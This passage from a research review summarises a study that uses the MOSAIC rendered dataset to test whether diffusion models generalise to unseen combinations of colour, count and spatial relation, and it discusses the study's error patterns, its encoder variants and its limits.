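The best check on whether the synthetic findings carry over comes from data that look more realistic but still have known factors. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, used a 3D renderer to produce such a collection, called MOSAIC. It covers three tasks:

- *attribution:* a sphere and a cube, each in one of ten colours;
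- *counting:* one to ten spheres;
- *spatial relations:* a second sphere at one of ten angles around a brown one.

In the composition tests, the sphere's colour also varies in the counting and spatial-relations tasks, so each task has a 10 × 10 grid of combinations. Jeong and colleagues withheld up to eight of the grid's ten diagonals from training, which still left every individual value in the training set. With eight diagonals withheld, each value appears with only two values of the other attribute. The researchers kept the number of training images nearly constant however many diagonals they withheld.

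They trained a U-Net and a diffusion transformer, each with about 90 million parameters, and checked the images with classifiers. The transformer drew familiar colour pairs and angles reliably. Its accuracy on withheld combinations fell as more diagonals were withheld, least for attribution and most for spatial relations. Larger training sets helped but did not remove the decline, and longer training did not help. The U-Net showed the same overall pattern. This agrees with Sethi and colleagues' finding that the number of combinations in training matters.

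The errors are relevant to continuity because some of them followed the order of the values. With half the combinations missing, the transformer tended to replace a colour with a similar one and to draw one object too many or too few. The request gave each value as a one-hot label, which contains no order, so any order in these errors must have come from the images. This is weak evidence of an ordered code, since any network could easily omit one of ten spheres. Errors in angle were scattered, although angles also have a natural order. No test withheld a value altogether, so the study doesn't measure interpolation.

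The request was also factorised from the start, with a small encoder processing the two properties independently and passing them to the image model as separate tokens. Replacing it with a frozen encoder, trained beforehand to keep concepts distinct, barely helped the U-Net. It helped the transformer more, about as much as CLIP text embeddings did, but accuracy still fell as more combinations were missing from the training data. Separate inputs were not enough to prevent this, as with the 2025 decoder. The benefit from CLIP need not contradict the earlier experiments in which text did worse than numbers, because those numbers were ordered and exact, unlike the one-hot labels here.

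Counting was difficult even without withheld combinations. With 2,000 training images, the models memorised the training set and were almost always right. Accuracy dropped at 10,000 and 50,000 images, where memorising was no longer possible, and recovered at 100,000. With 10,000 images, the U-Net always drew the right number of spheres when the number was one, but only 44% of the time when it was ten.

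Fixing the layout made counting much easier. In a more realistic version with cars on textured backgrounds, accuracy with 10,000 images rose from 70.0% to 99.2% when each car had to stay in its own sector of a grid. In the original grid, n requested objects always fill the first n sectors, so the network can determine separately whether to fill each sector. This fits Bradley's account of local scores. The layout helped much less with withheld combinations, and it made their colours less accurate.

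Jeong and colleagues also tested pairs from a more varied set of ten objects, including a dog, a couch and a laptop, with changing viewpoints and objects that partly hid each other. Accuracy on unseen pairs again fell quickly as more pairs were left out of training, and the model often drew only one object. When they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on 1,500 captioned images, it improved at spatial relations but got worse at counting. That experiment tested familiar prompts, so it supports the finding about counting but not the one about composition.

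Jeong and colleagues conclude that the failures reflect a fundamental limitation of current diffusion models. Their evidence for composition comes from fairly small models trained on at most 100,000 images, so it cannot show how much better a far larger model would do. They examined the encoded requests but not the activations inside the image models. MOSAIC would suit a study of those activations well, because its complete grids would let researchers compute the interaction share at each layer and compare it with accuracy on the withheld pairs.
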